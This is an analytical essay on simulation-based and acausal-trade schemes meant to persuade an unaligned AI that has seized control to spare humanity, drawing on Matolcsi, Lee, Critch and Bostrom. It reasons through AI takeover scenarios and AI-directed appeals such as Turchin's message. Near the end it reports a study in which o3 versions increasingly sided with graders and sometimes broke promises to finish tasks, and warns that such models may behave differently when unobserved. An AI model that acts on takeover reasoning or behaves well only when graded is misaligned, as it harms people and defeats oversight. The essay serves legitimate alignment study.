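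Matolcsi thinks the successful civilisation has at least as good a reason to simulate the moment as the unaligned AI does, and probably a better one. If so, the simulators are at least as likely to be friendly to humans as humanity is to succeed. If humanity succeeds 20% of the time, at least 20% of these simulators should be friendly.

The civilisation's better reason is fear of AI. Before anyone knows how AI will turn out, many people are afraid that it will kill everyone they love, and they would gladly give up a few distant planets to prevent that. A civilisation that succeeds after such doubt will contain people who wanted insurance. Most of its members may think the scheme wastes planets, but a small number of people who lived through the danger could provide the planets from their own share.

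Public statements provide evidence that such people exist. Matolcsi says that giving an AI this evidence was his main reason for writing the essay, and that he is willing to put a lot of his own resources into the scheme if he lives to see a good outcome. If an unaligned AI has taken over his world, he will not be the one who rewards it, but his statement is still evidence that civilisations like his produce people who would, including the civilisations that succeeded. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* is a similar statement. It addresses the AI directly and argues that the AI is probably inside a simulation, perhaps one of several nested levels, that tests its benevolence to humans. In 2007, on the same blog as his lists, Nelson proposed an "Open Promise", in which people undertake to keep whichever promise a later AI judges would have helped most. Keeping it could take no more than about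 one part in 100,000 of their resources.

These statements are easy to make while the danger lasts, so each is weak evidence about what anyone would do afterwards. The inference can still hold if few successful civilisations run simulations. If only one in a hundred did, it could make up for the other 99 by running a hundred times as many as each would have run.

Matolcsi counts any civilisation roughly similar to ours as a possible source of the simulators offering the bargain, including those that could have developed from the world of 200 years ago, and not only the civilisation the AI has overthrown. If the AI considers a wider range of civilisations, it is more likely that some of them succeeded, but it can learn less about their wishes from the people around it. He also suggests that the simulators might make the simulated civilisation less competent than their own, or its universe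 smaller. An AI that saw humans failing badly could therefore still believe that more successful simulators exist. But an AI that takes such alterations seriously has less reason to think that its simulators resemble the humans it can see.

### How much rival simulators matter

Matolcsi includes "too many possible simulators" among the ways his plan could fail. If the AI finds many other good reasons why someone would simulate its world, it might ignore simulators altogether, or it might obey the most likely ones, whether or not they care about humans. He cannot rule this out, but he thinks it quite unlikely that many other hypotheses about the simulators are about as likely as a successful humanity.

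He offers little support for this beyond the argument from motive. But the scheme needs less than he claims, as the arithmetic shows. For every AI that has really taken over, let there be a simulated AIs whose simulators pay ten planets for sparing humans, i whose simulators don't care, and d whose simulators pay ten planets for taking the Earth. An AI that spares the humans then expects to gain

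(10a − 10d − 1) / (1 + a + i + d)

planets, compared with taking the Earth.

| Friendly (a) | Indifferent (i) | Opposed (d) | Expected gain from sparing humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 98 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2.75 |

Indifferent simulators reduce the AI's gain from the bargain but can't make it negative, however many there are, because the AI loses nothing it values by giving up a simulated planet. People who simulate the period for entertainment or historical research therefore don't prevent the bargain, even if they far outnumber the friendly simulators. A friendly simulation need not be the most likely hypothesis, as long as friendly simulators run more than one simulation for every ten real takeovers and nobody rewards the opposite behaviour.

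This holds if the AI thinks that all these simulators exist somewhere, so that each new kind adds to the total number of simulations. If it thinks that only one kind exists but doesn't know which, each new candidate lowers the probability of the friendly simulators, which is the dilution described earlier. An AI that believes the universe is very large and contains many civilisations has more reason to think that all these kinds of simulators exist.

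Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in reply to Matolcsi that unaligned AIs that have won could also simulate young AIs, perhaps in greater numbers than humans do if they win more often. If these simulators reward nothing, they are indifferent to the scheme. To oppose it, they would have to reward ruthlessness, and it is hard to see why they would. An unaligned AI that values planets in proportion to their number has no reason to give up more than one planet to stop another AI from giving one up, even if the two share goals. Some humans would give up ten to save an Earth. Matolcsi therefore expects that unaligned AIs would find it hard to outbid humanity.

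Aliens would be more likely to simulate their own past than ours, so a world full of humans suggests simulators with some particular interest in humans. But aliens who wanted to bargain with AIs built by other species would have to simulate those species too. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, guesses that about half of all resources belong to evolved life, that evolved life cares a lot about not being exterminated, and that it is often willing to give up a moderate amount of resources to rescue other species. Such aliens would count as friendly in the table. Aliens who want something unrelated, such as unbroken rocks, would not penalise an AI for sparing humans, and the AI could satisfy them too if protecting the rocks took few enough resources. The scheme is threatened only if many simulators actively want the humans dead or need the Earth for themselves. None of the motives considered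 here gives them much reason to give up ten planets for that, though there may be motives that nobody has thought of.

### Ethical limits as evidence about the simulators

Matolcsi limits what the simulators may do, and an AI that knows these limits can use them as clues. He rejects threats, so the simulators must not torture an AI that refuses to cooperate, and even that AI should have gained something by existing. His reasons are mostly moral, but he also doesn't want the offer to count as a threat, because a well-designed agent may refuse all threats as a policy. Nelson's plan had this problem because it relied on switching the AI off. His 2012 list mentions an AI that regards such deterrence as coercion and ignores it or retaliates. Matolcsi's terms for an AI that wants only to survive come close to the same problem, since it faces at least a 75% chance of being switched off if it harms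 humans unnecessarily. He could reply that this AI would never have existed without the simulators.

His other main limit is that everyone the simulators create should end up happy to have been created. He would prefer the simulated humans to be imitations without experiences, or actors from outside who have agreed to play the part. If the AI would notice the difference, the simulators should give conscious humans an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering. The limit also applies to the reward, so the AI may not use its ten planets to torture anyone. An AI that loves hunting foxes might get thirty planets instead if it hunts only robot foxes with no feelings.

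If the simulators refuse to create some kinds of world, an agent that finds itself in such a world can conclude that they did not make it. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that is always miserable but doesn't want to die, because it still wants to fill the universe with paperclips. It could conclude that kind simulators would never have created it, so it must be in base reality and can safely kill everyone. He accepts this gap in the scheme rather than allow the simulators to create such a life. But he can't forbid them to create conscious AIs, because then any AI that knew it was conscious would also know that it was not in one of their simulations.

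The simulators' kindness could therefore prevent the trade as well as make it possible. Nelson's Open Promise exempted everyone from doing anything they considered blatantly unethical, and *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* acknowledges that later ethical rules might forbid the simulations altogether. A civilisation that cares enough about strangers to give up ten planets to save their lives might also refuse to simulate a history with as much suffering as ours. An AI that sees this suffering still can't rule out kind simulators, because it can't tell whether the humans around it are conscious or what happens to them afterwards.

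### What humans in the same simulation can infer

Each human, unlike the AI, knows that at least one person in the world is conscious. Matolcsi takes this as some evidence that he is not in exactly the kind of simulation he proposes, because he would rather not put conscious humans in it. The evidence isn't decisive, because the simulators may have judged that an afterlife would make this acceptable. He still thinks the argument that should persuade the AI that it is probably in a simulation should persuade us too.

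But the conclusion is much less useful to humans than to the AI. The AI has a clear best guess about what its simulators want, and Matolcsi concedes that humans have none. In his scheme the simulators are testing the AI and may expect nothing from the humans. A human in such a simulation could correctly guess who was running it and still not know of any act that would earn a reward.

An unaligned AI that had won in its own world could also test humans, by simulating some who are about to succeed and rewarding those who set aside resources for its goals. The humans would then have to guess what those goals were. In an earlier comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares pointed out that some unaligned AIs would make paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and that perhaps only a small share would have any one goal. An AI that thinks about human simulators has an easier task, because nearly all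 such simulators would want to keep humans alive. The human simulators' task is also easy, because they can examine the AI they have simulated and reward it with whatever it values.

Some people argue that humans should act as if they were in base reality, because there they might fill a whole universe with good things, while in a simulation they could hope for a few planets at most. Matolcsi is not persuaded, because the simulators' universe may be so much larger than ours that a tiny slice of it would be worth more. But he cannot say how to earn that slice, and he tentatively concludes that living in a simulation should not change what we do. His only guess about what the simulators value is ordinary morality, such as treating others as one would like to be treated. He also thinks it may be wise to be especially kind to young AIs, since their descendants might be running the simulation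 and might care about their ancestors. He finds it a little suspicious that the existence of simulators should make so little practical difference, and he sometimes tries praying in case they answer.

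## The view that most simulators would want some of the same things

Matolcsi guesses that simulators value ordinary morality, which suggests another way to deal with underdetermination. If many of the possible simulators want the same few things, they all add to the share who would reward the same act, so an agent may not need to know which of them is simulating it.

Knight Lee thinks the act most simulators would want might be kindness to the weak. Andrew Critch has proposed respect for boundaries, and Nick Bostrom has proposed respect for whatever norms the most powerful agents in existence maintain.

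### Kindness to everyone weaker

Lee's post *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* prompted Matolcsi's objection about octopuses and crystal people. The post describes tests that humans might run in the far future, with help from a friendly AI much more capable than any person. The humans would simulate a world whose rulers believe they have absolute power, and watch how the rulers treat everyone weaker.

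In Lee's example, the rulers are a cabal of old ladies who have mastered wizardry. If the wizards decide to torture people, the simulators replace the victims with actors. A few inhabitants warn the wizards that they may be in a test, but the warnings sound just like a victim's desperate pleading. After some years, the simulators bring the wizards into the real world and tell them that magic doesn't exist. Wizards who showed some mercy get control of resources there, and the others become ordinary citizens. The simulators don't punish anyone harshly, because they might be in such a test themselves.

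Wizards who could reason freely from first principles would soon doubt their world, so the simulators edit their minds until the existence of magic seems mathematically proven. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can prevent a mind from thinking about certain parts of mathematics and supply observations that support false mathematical claims. If a wizard notices a contradiction, the simulators return her mind to an earlier state and edit it again. The edits concern what Lee calls "Kingmaker Logic", the part of mathematics and logic that determines which kind of agent ends up ruling, including how hard it is to build an AI that shares its makers' values.

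Lee needs this device because, under Matolcsi's scheme, nobody would reward the AI if civilisations like ours never succeed. An AI that can't rule out edits to its own reasoning can't be certain that humans always lose, even if it has a proof.

He also thinks that ordinary simulations are a bad deal for humans when the AI follows UDT and wants as many paperclips as possible across all worlds. To get such an AI to leave humans a planet, simulators have to give it more than a planet's worth of paperclips elsewhere, and they could have used those resources for humans directly. A trade across logical possibilities works more like insurance. Suppose that building an AI with human values is either easy everywhere or hard everywhere, with even odds. Without a deal, humans get everything or nothing. If each side promises the other 1% of its resources if it wins, humans get 99% or 1%. Their average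 share is still 50%, but they are better off if they care much more about surviving at all than about the last 1%. An AI that cares much more about its first 1% than its last gains too. Matolcsi agreed that reducing this kind of risk could make such trades worth trying eventually.

A commenter objected that a powerful civilisation that had already solved its problem with AI would have no reason to run these tests. Lee replied that other conflicts could provide the motive, as long as one side feared losing completely. He claims only that his tests would leave an AI unable to rule out a remote possibility that it was in one, which might be enough for it to spend 0.0000001% of the universe on being kind. That is ten trillion of the 10²² stars within reach. If the reward is worth as much to the AI as everything it controls, giving up this billionth makes sense once the probability of being in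 a test exceeds about one in a billion.

Many other strange hypotheses also meet a threshold this low, including tests that reward ruthlessness. Because kindness requires so little, the case for it easily holds even if many simulators are indifferent to it, but fails if rewards for ruthlessness offset the rewards for kindness. Lee therefore needs a reason to think that simulators who oppose kindness are rare, and a rule for whom to be kind to.

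### "Agent", "existing" and the argument from evolution

His rule is to be kind to all weaker agents that exist. Matolcsi worries that the AI would run out of room under looser notions of "agent" and "existing". Suppose the AI divides its ten trillion stars among ten million species, so that each gets a million. If it drops "existing" and includes every possible agent whose design fits in 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ designs, and about 10¹⁷ of them have to share each star. Describing any real animal would take far more than 100 digits, and a limit that high would allow far more designs. The AI has to decide which agents count, and a choice that seems natural to humans may not be the one its simulators have in mind.

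Matolcsi would normally worry less about this, because he thinks "agent" is a fairly natural concept that might even have a good mathematical definition. But an AI that suspects its simulators of distorting logic can't rely on such a definition. He adds that it may also be unable to treat a rule's shortness as a sign that simulators want it. The possibility of distorted logic, which keeps the AI from being certain of its victory, also makes it harder for the AI to work out what the test rewards.

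Lee replied with a narrower version, in which the simulators would alter only an AI's apparent chance of taking over and would reward it for sharing with humans in particular. Matolcsi thought this might work, though he wasn't sure that one can speak of "humans" where logic is different. This version also no longer relies on a demand that most simulators share, since it requires simulators who care about humans.

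The argument from evolution began with a worry that some weaker agents might want humans to be miserable, more strongly than humans want to avoid it, and that a kind AI would have to take their wishes into account. Lee thinks such agents are unlikely to exist because of convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages under similar pressures tend to develop similar traits, as birds and bats both developed wings. He admits that humans enjoy some blood sports, but he doubts that we would vote to make fish miserable if an AI said it was sparing us in case a test required kindness, and asked us how it should treat fish.

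Matolcsi answered that beings from a world with different logic need not have evolved at all. He has no idea how to determine the distribution of such beings, or what fraction of them enjoys torture. The same problem arises in the less exotic case where the simulators are AIs, whose goals come from how they were built. Even if the simulators evolved, the argument supports less than Lee needs. Evolution may make cruelty for its own sake rare, because hurting others for no benefit wastes effort, but it produces plenty of indifference. The argument is therefore a reason to think that few simulators penalise kindness, but much weaker evidence that many would reward it.

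Evolution also may not converge on minds like ours. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay about Bostrom's proposal, cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that human cognition and technology are recent accidents. Octopuses also have dexterous limbs, but they have built nothing comparable. Lee could reply that octopuses don't run simulations, so the lineages that matter are the few that developed advanced technology, and perhaps no species can do that without a lot of cooperation.

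How much the unevolved simulators matter depends on how large the reward for kindness is compared with what the agent gives up by being kind. Suppose that 60% of simulators evolved, and that among these the supporters of kindness lead its opponents by 20 percentage points, which adds 12 points to the overall lead. If the lead among the other 40% could be anywhere from −10 to +10 points, the overall lead is between 8 and 16. With the figures used earlier (q of 1/2, a reward of 10 and a loss of 1 from being kind), the lead has to exceed 10 points, so the agent can't tell whether to be kind. With a reward of 1,000, the lead has to exceed only a tenth of a point, so kindness is worthwhile throughout the range. The unevolved simulators would then have to oppose kindness by about 30 points to prevent the trade. An agent can therefore tolerate a good deal of ignorance about them if it has some basis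 for the 60% and the 20 points, but it has no such basis once the simulators may come from worlds with different logic.

Matolcsi prefers that the first deal be between the winners of the AI race in different Everett branches that separated when the race began. Their coalition would approach stranger partners only later. Lee accepted that an AI might sensibly trade in that order, but said it should still eventually make the trade he proposed.

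### Common norms instead of one-to-one deals

In 2023 Andrew Critch, who had earlier proved the result about FairBots, proposed "acausal normalcy", the idea that norms common to many civilisations matter more than deals with any one of them. He first criticised a familiar story about how acausal trade works. In the story, civilisation A wants animals to have happy lives, and civilisation B wants beautiful paperclips. A simulates B to find out what B would agree to, but B is also simulating A. A's simulation of B must then contain B's simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on without end. Somewhere in these nested simulations, the two are supposed to agree that A will make paperclips and B will look after animals.

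Critch objects that this is a very inefficient way to agree. If each level uses a tenth of its computing power to simulate the level inside it, the tenth level has a ten-billionth of the original power, and infinitely many levels remain. The civilisations would do better to write proofs about each other, because an argument can refer to itself without containing a full copy of itself.

He recommends Payor's lemma, a result in the logic of provability. Let x be the statement that A and B both cooperate, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose each civilisation's policy is to cooperate if it can prove that □x implies x. A six-line proof then shows that both cooperate.

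1. x → (□x → x). This is true of any statement.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If x is provable, so is anything that follows from it by line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This describes the two policies.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 has just been proved, so it is provable.
6. x. By lines 3 and 5, both civilisations cooperate.

Neither civilisation has run the other, and the regress has disappeared. Critch thinks reflection on norms can avoid a regress in the same way. A civilisation can ask whether others who reflected on a norm would support it and, if they would, support it too.

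The refutation applies to complete nesting, but A could simulate B with less computation by putting a rough guess in place of the inner simulation, so some traders may still find simulations useful. The lemma also assumes that each side knows the other's policy. An agent inside a simulation doesn't know its simulator's policy and can't simulate the simulator in return. Critch shows that the agent could reach an agreement by reasoning alone, but it would need premises to reason from.

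He answers that it should reason about what civilisations in general would approve of. An act that many of them value may bring rewards from many at once, and civilisations can also influence which norms prevail, for instance by refusing certain trades. Whether an agent can weigh the values of a whole population in this way is a separate problem. The norms he thinks most likely to be common concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means affecting what lies behind it only with consent. The same norm would require a civilisation to get our consent before visiting Earth.

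In *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal*, Critch (2026) imagines asking beings throughout the cosmos whether stealing is good or bad, with each trying to give the same answer as everyone else. He argues that they would say "bad". That answer would be a Schelling point, a choice that parties who cannot communicate converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. Critch thinks it reasonably likely that someone outside is observing the Earth, and he expects attention to such norms to make these observers less likely to shut us down.

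Commenters questioned whether the answer would be so uniform. Wei Dai described a civilisation of countless agents serving one central intelligence, which takes resources from them whenever that is efficient, much as a programmer today stops a coding program that has gone wrong. Such a civilisation might think stealing is good, or might never think about it. Another commenter distinguished stealing within one's own group from stealing from outsiders, which some civilisations may favour. Critch replied that groups are members of a larger system, which can prosper through trade or destroy itself through conflict, so stealing between groups is ordinary stealing on a larger scale. His reply is plausible where groups can trade with or fight each other, but a simulated civilisation can do neither with its simulators.

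Schelling points also depend on who is playing. The Eiffel Tower seems the obvious place to meet in Paris if none has been agreed, but a commenter who had lived in the city for most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Google's Gemini model suggested the tower when he asked in English and the square when he asked in French.

The larger difficulty for an agent hoping for a reward is that simulators may recognise a norm without acting on it. Critch himself distinguishes the two, citing communities he knew where most people were having premarital sex, although anyone asked to match the majority's answer would have said it was bad. Simulators might likewise all know that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer and still not reward agents who don't steal. Critch is also less sure that the norms protect beings with no power, as Lee's rule requires. He speculates that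 they do, because anyone might become powerless one day and would want protection if that happened.

### The cosmic host

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligent AIs or gods. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, an outline draft on his website, Bostrom (2024) argues that there probably is a host and that it may maintain norms. If we are in a simulation, our simulator is one possible member.

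Norms could arise because advanced civilisations come to want similar things as they develop, through contact, or because each member of the host predicts what the others will do and adjusts its own choices. Bostrom thinks newcomers have both prudent and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudent reason is that the host may be able to affect things they care about. On the moral side, a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open may have reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. The host may also know more about morality than we do.

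An agent who knows nothing about its own simulator could still guess what that simulator rewards from what the host as a whole approves of. Bostrom compares our situation to that of a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. Only the junior manager can affect the worker directly, but the worker has reason to consider what the senior manager wants, because that influences how the junior manager will react. Similarly, a simulator may care what more powerful civilisations think, or suspect that it is in a simulation too.

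To do this, it has to know what the host approves of. Bostrom concedes that without direct communication, we may be able to learn the host's view of morality only by thinking about morality ourselves. He suggests imagining how a dispute looks to a disinterested observer, and asking what moral views beings with other cultures or evolutionary origins would reach. We could also keep our options open until we hear from the host or come closer to its level of understanding. He expects a superintelligent AI to be better than we are at working out the norms. But the norms may apply to us before then, and some of the prudent reasons for obeying them may depend on our present ignorance, so an agent that learned its exact situation might no longer have those reasons.

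Two years earlier, Bostrom had guessed at the content of the host's norms. He suggested that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, promote cooperation that benefits everyone, secure resources to be used later under those norms, and be modest and willing to learn. He thought the norms might even have a summary anyone can understand, such as "Loving kindness".

Several of these guesses presuppose what the agent is trying to find out. For example, it can't avoid harming what the host cares about until it knows what that is. *What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out the assumptions behind the proposal, each of which depends on the ones before it. They include that advanced civilisations are rational, can coordinate and have stable preferences about the cosmos, that some of these preferences give us reasons to act, and that an AI could discover them. Some civilisations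 might prefer to hide or to leave others alone. The essay describes one speculative theory in which advanced civilisations avoid influencing younger ones in order to preserve their diversity. It also reports early tests in which language models tended to keep a human-centred outlook even under instructions meant to shift it. If future AIs inherit this bias, they may attribute human norms to the host regardless of what it wants.

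The essay's definition of a norm doesn't fit simulators well. It says a norm persists because several parties expect each other to comply. If one party can impose a rule with almost no loss to itself, the rule is domination, not a norm. A simulator has this kind of power over the agents it simulates, so cosmic norms would bind it only through its relations with its peers. It may have no peers who can see what it does.

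Simulators could be alike in every respect and still want different things from us if their goals refer to themselves. Bostrom imagines that every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself. Building another AI that wants high reward for itself would copy their values without benefiting them. They would prefer an AI that wanted *them* to get high reward.

### Inferred norms and familiar ones

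Critch expects the shared norms to favour nonviolence, cooperation, honesty, charity and mercy. Lee ends his post by asking readers to be kind to unfortunate people, weaker countries and animals. Bostrom's good newcomer is peace-loving, industrious and humble. These are all human ideals that most of the authors' readers would have endorsed before hearing of simulators. That doesn't make them wrong, since a norm that is common in the cosmos might well be common here too. But it is a reason to check whether the argument for each norm supports it without relying on the author's own morality.

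Lee expects humans to run karma tests partly because they value divine justice for its own sake, a value other simulators may not share. For those simulators, he relies on the fear of total defeat. That fear could explain why a losing side would reward mercy towards itself, but a further argument is needed to show that it would reward mercy towards every weaker being.

Critch has a better case. When Wei Dai suggested that Critch had chosen stealing because humans find it important, Critch replied that he had started by trying to describe mathematically what separates an agent from its environment. He noticed that wherever agents last, there are tendencies to respect their boundaries, and only then looked for an English word for taking something out through another's boundary. This is an inference, but it supports a weaker norm than the one he draws. For an agent to last, something has to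 protect its boundary, but its own defences may be enough. Every animal on Earth lives by breaking the boundaries of other organisms, and animals have lasted for hundreds of millions of years.

Bostrom himself gives a reason to expect norms to vary with the beings who make them. He attributes the moral importance of suffering to how human minds work. Pleasure and pain train us, so we give them weight in our decisions, and communities of beings trained this way tend to develop norms that do the same. If he is right, beings that were not trained by anything like pain might give suffering no special place in their norms. He also thinks that powerful parties have more influence on norms, and that protection for the weak may depend on altruists or on the accidents of past political deals.

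Bostrom reaches less familiar results when he reasons from who the host's members might be. He considers a host that consists mostly of AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended values. If such failures generally lead to the same goal, the host may want our next AI to fail as well, because it would then share that goal. If they lead to many competing goals that each require unlimited resources, the host may prefer that we succeed, because human wants are easier to satisfy. Most people, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The two hosts may therefore want opposite outcomes, and the agent has to know who the members are to tell which outcome to aim for.

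## The view that a trade can be defined by description, without naming the partner

An agent that can't tell which of these hosts exists could still resolve to do whatever the host wants. It could do the same for its own simulators. "Serve whatever those who run this simulation value" is a complete instruction, and an agent can adopt it without knowing whether the simulators care about humans, octopuses or unbroken rocks.

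### A definite goal without guidance

A man could leave his house to his niece, or to whoever is looking after his dog when he dies. The second will is no vaguer than the first, but the executor has to find out who has the dog before he can act on it. He will then give the house to the right person, even if the niece has moved abroad and a neighbour has taken the dog in.

An agent that concludes its simulators are humanity's descendants, and so decides to serve humans, has named its partner. If it is wrong about who the simulators are, it will keep serving people who can't reward it. An agent that decides to serve whoever runs the simulation avoids this mistake, but it still has to work out who the simulators are.

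Suppose an agent knows it is in a simulation, with a 60% chance that its simulators want a planet left alone and a 40% chance that they want it turned into housing. Either kind rewards the agent with 10 units of value for doing what it wants. An agent committed to leaving the planet alone expects 6. An agent committed to a description, "whatever my simulators want", also expects 6, because without further evidence it should act on the likelier preference. If it then finds a clue that identifies the right kind 80% of the time, it should follow the clue and can expect 8. Committing to the description is better than naming one kind of simulator only once such evidence arrives. Until then, the agent faces the same dilution, cancellation and conflict as before.

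The description also needs careful wording, because a simulator who values opera may offer nothing for a simulated performance. To trade, the agent needs to know what its simulators would reward, which may be only a small part of what they value.

### The Hail Mary proposal

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) proposes building an AI whose goal refers to other agents by description. The proposal addresses a problem in AI safety: the values we know how to program are unsafe, and we don't know how to program safe ones. We could probably program an AI to calculate as many digits of π as possible, but it would have no reason to leave us alive. We can't yet program one to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

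Bostrom's "Hail Mary" fallback, named after the last-ditch pass in American football, would have the AI try to follow the lead of other superintelligent AIs that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse. If some of those AIs have values close to ours, the result could be much better than a universe full of paperclips.

In the original version, the AI would copy whatever physical structures it believed alien AIs build. It would rarely know these structures exactly, so the programmers would have to define what counts as a good approximation. A crude physical measure might wrongly rate a large person as more similar to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to a small person. The programmers would also have to define space, time and matter.

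A later version replaces copying with a hypothetical question. Our AI searches its model of the world for alien superintelligences. It then works out how each would answer if a message appeared on a screen in front of it, describing our AI and asking what program our AI should run. The screen is hypothetical, but our AI acts on the answer.

This might be easier to program than human values because the aliens would do the hardest part. The programmers would have to define a superintelligent agent, a way of questioning it, and a hypothetical situation, but not happiness or fairness. An alien AI that knows how to encode its makers' values could reply with a program that does so. It could equally reply with one that serves only itself, so Bostrom suggests consulting many AIs, or selecting those with a promising origin. He says significant difficulties remain, and claims only that having several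 such schemes is useful because one may prove feasible.

An agent in a simulation could ask the same hypothetical question about its simulators. This makes the instruction more precise, since what they would say if asked is clearer than what they value. But the agent has to answer from its own model of the simulators, so the answer will be wrong if the model is wrong.

### Value porosity

Bostrom's last version uses acausal trade. He gives the AI an additional, "porous" value that covers a huge volume of space. Anyone can satisfy it in their own part of that space with few resources. For example, the AI might want every region the size of our observable universe to contain a "cookie", a particular one-megabyte data file. It can't put cookies in distant regions itself, but the AIs there can make them using almost no resources. It should therefore be willing to give those AIs some influence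 over its actions in return for cookies.

Let U₁ be the value that the programmers tried to give the AI, and U₂ the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie. When U₁ is not negative, the AI's overall utility is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂,

where γ is the weight on cookies and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in them even if U₁ is zero. Suppose the programmers fail, so that U₁ counts paperclips and rises in proportion to the galaxies that the AI controls. With γ at 0.1, persuading 1% of alien AIs to make cookies multiplies U₁ by 1.001. An AI with 10¹¹ galaxies would give up about a thousandth of them for this, or 10⁸. Bostrom writes 10⁹, which doesn't follow from his formula.

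Some of those galaxies could go to humans. Suppose the alien AIs capture 1% of the surplus, only 1% of them are at all friendly to humans, and friendly values have only 1% of the influence among those. Humans would still get about 100 galaxies (a thousand, on Bostrom's figure). The calculation assumes that the other alien AIs are, on balance, indifferent to humans. If they were even slightly hostile on balance, they could outbid the friendly ones, as in the cancellation case.

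Aliens who wanted to help us wouldn't need to know who we are. They could ask an AI to look after the civilisation that built it, and the AI would know from its surroundings which civilisation that was. Simulators could likewise promise an agent more of whatever it turns out to want.

The cookie has to be easy for another superintelligence to guess but hard for a civilisation at our level to find, since Bostrom wants to trade with AIs that have something to offer. The guess need not be exact, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different files if each took no more resources than a floppy disk. An agent trying to please unknown simulators can cover many guesses this way only if each demand takes similarly few resources to meet. It could store many files in case one of them is wanted, but it can't satisfy both a simulator that wants a planet preserved and one that wants the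 same planet used up.

The description of the trading partners also causes problems. If U₂ were the fraction of regions with a cookie, and only one region in 10²⁰⁰ had a superintelligence, no possible trade would noticeably change U₂. Bostrom therefore counts superintelligences instead of regions. But then an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself, so he counts only superintelligences that originated independently. Our AI might still raise the fraction by preventing new AIs from arising, so he considers excluding any AI that ours could have affected. This exclusion makes it slightly more likely that nobody fits the description.

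He adds two more restrictions. If too many aliens made cookies, each one's share of influence would shrink until it was worth only the resources needed to make a cookie, so the AI should care only about some fixed number of the nearest ones. If other AIs wanted the same cookies, ours could benefit from them without giving anything in return, so a cookie should count only if someone made it specifically to trade with ours.

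Bostrom also explains why the human genome would fail as a cookie for trading only with AIs from humanlike civilisations. Those AIs could look it up in their own records, and others couldn't guess it. But in a small universe probably nobody else has our DNA, and a universe large enough to contain others who do would also contain so many civilisations that almost any genome would be a cookie for some AI. An alien could make a genome at random and find a trading partner, so the cookie would no longer select partners like us.

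### Predicting the reward without writing it down

Bostrom wanted to avoid programming human values by hand, and Matolcsi argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the ten-planet scheme avoids this too. Soares had objected that an AI willing to give humans something would still not give them what they really want, because nobody knows how to specify it. Matolcsi replies that nobody needs to specify it, because predicting what humanity's descendants would reward is the same kind of problem as predicting human approval in training.

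Matolcsi admits that this prediction is harder because the AI has never interacted with the simulators, but he understates the difference. In training, people corrected the AI's guesses, whereas simulators who reveal themselves only after the AI has acted can't correct it in time. An AI that has learned to predict human raters will probably fall back on what it knows about humans when it has to predict a rater it has never met. This works if the simulators resemble humans, which is why he assumes that they are our descendants. The prediction argument therefore shows how the AI could serve a partner it has already identified, but it doesn't help with crystal people.

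Some evidence suggests that an AI can act on a grader's wishes without feedback about them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a compact way of writing loops in computer code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers measured how far the model sided with the grader by comparing how often the two copies wrote compact loops.

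This difference tended to grow from early to late versions, while differences between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded also had a much larger effect on its honesty, including whether it broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task.

This supports Matolcsi in part, since the models had only read about these preferences. His essay could be one of the documents that teach a future AI what simulators reward. But the invented documents stated outright what the grader wanted, and an AI has no text from anyone it knows to be its simulator. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model that behaves well to please a grader could behave differently when nobody is grading it or when the grader has no power over it. An AI that has just taken over a planet may think it is in that position.

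### Simulations inside simulations

The description may also fit more than one party. Suppose our simulators are themselves simulated by people in base reality. Both groups could claim to run our world, our simulators because they started the program, and the people in base reality because it ultimately runs on their computers.

If "those who run this simulation" means the nearest operators, the agent should serve the people most likely to be watching it. They can reward it within their world, for example by giving it planets. But if the operators are themselves simulated, those planets are too, and an agent that wants real matter gains nothing from them. In the ten-planet scheme, a 50% chance that the simulators are simulated would halve the value of the offer, just as a 50% chance of a broken promise would. Matolcsi mentions that our descendants might be unable to conquer the universe if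 we are in a simulation, but sets the possibility aside.

If the description of the trading partner refers to the operators in base reality, the agent should serve people who can offer real matter in return but may not know that the agent exists. They might have simulated a whole universe to study its galaxies and never noticed that someone inside it had begun running simulations too.

The two readings agree if the nearest operators are trying to please the ones above them. But if everyone follows the instruction and nobody has other goals, it doesn't tell anyone at any level what to do. If a junior employee does whatever the manager wants, and the manager does whatever the director wants, the director has to want something. Base reality has nobody above it, so someone there must have values of their own for the instruction to work.

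### Operators who disagree

The operators of a simulation may want different things, and the description "what the operators value" doesn't specify how to weigh their preferences. Suppose ten people run the simulation. Seven want a planet left alone, and the other three, who own 80% of the computers, want it turned into housing. The agent should leave the planet alone if each person counts equally, but build the housing if preferences are weighted by computers owned.

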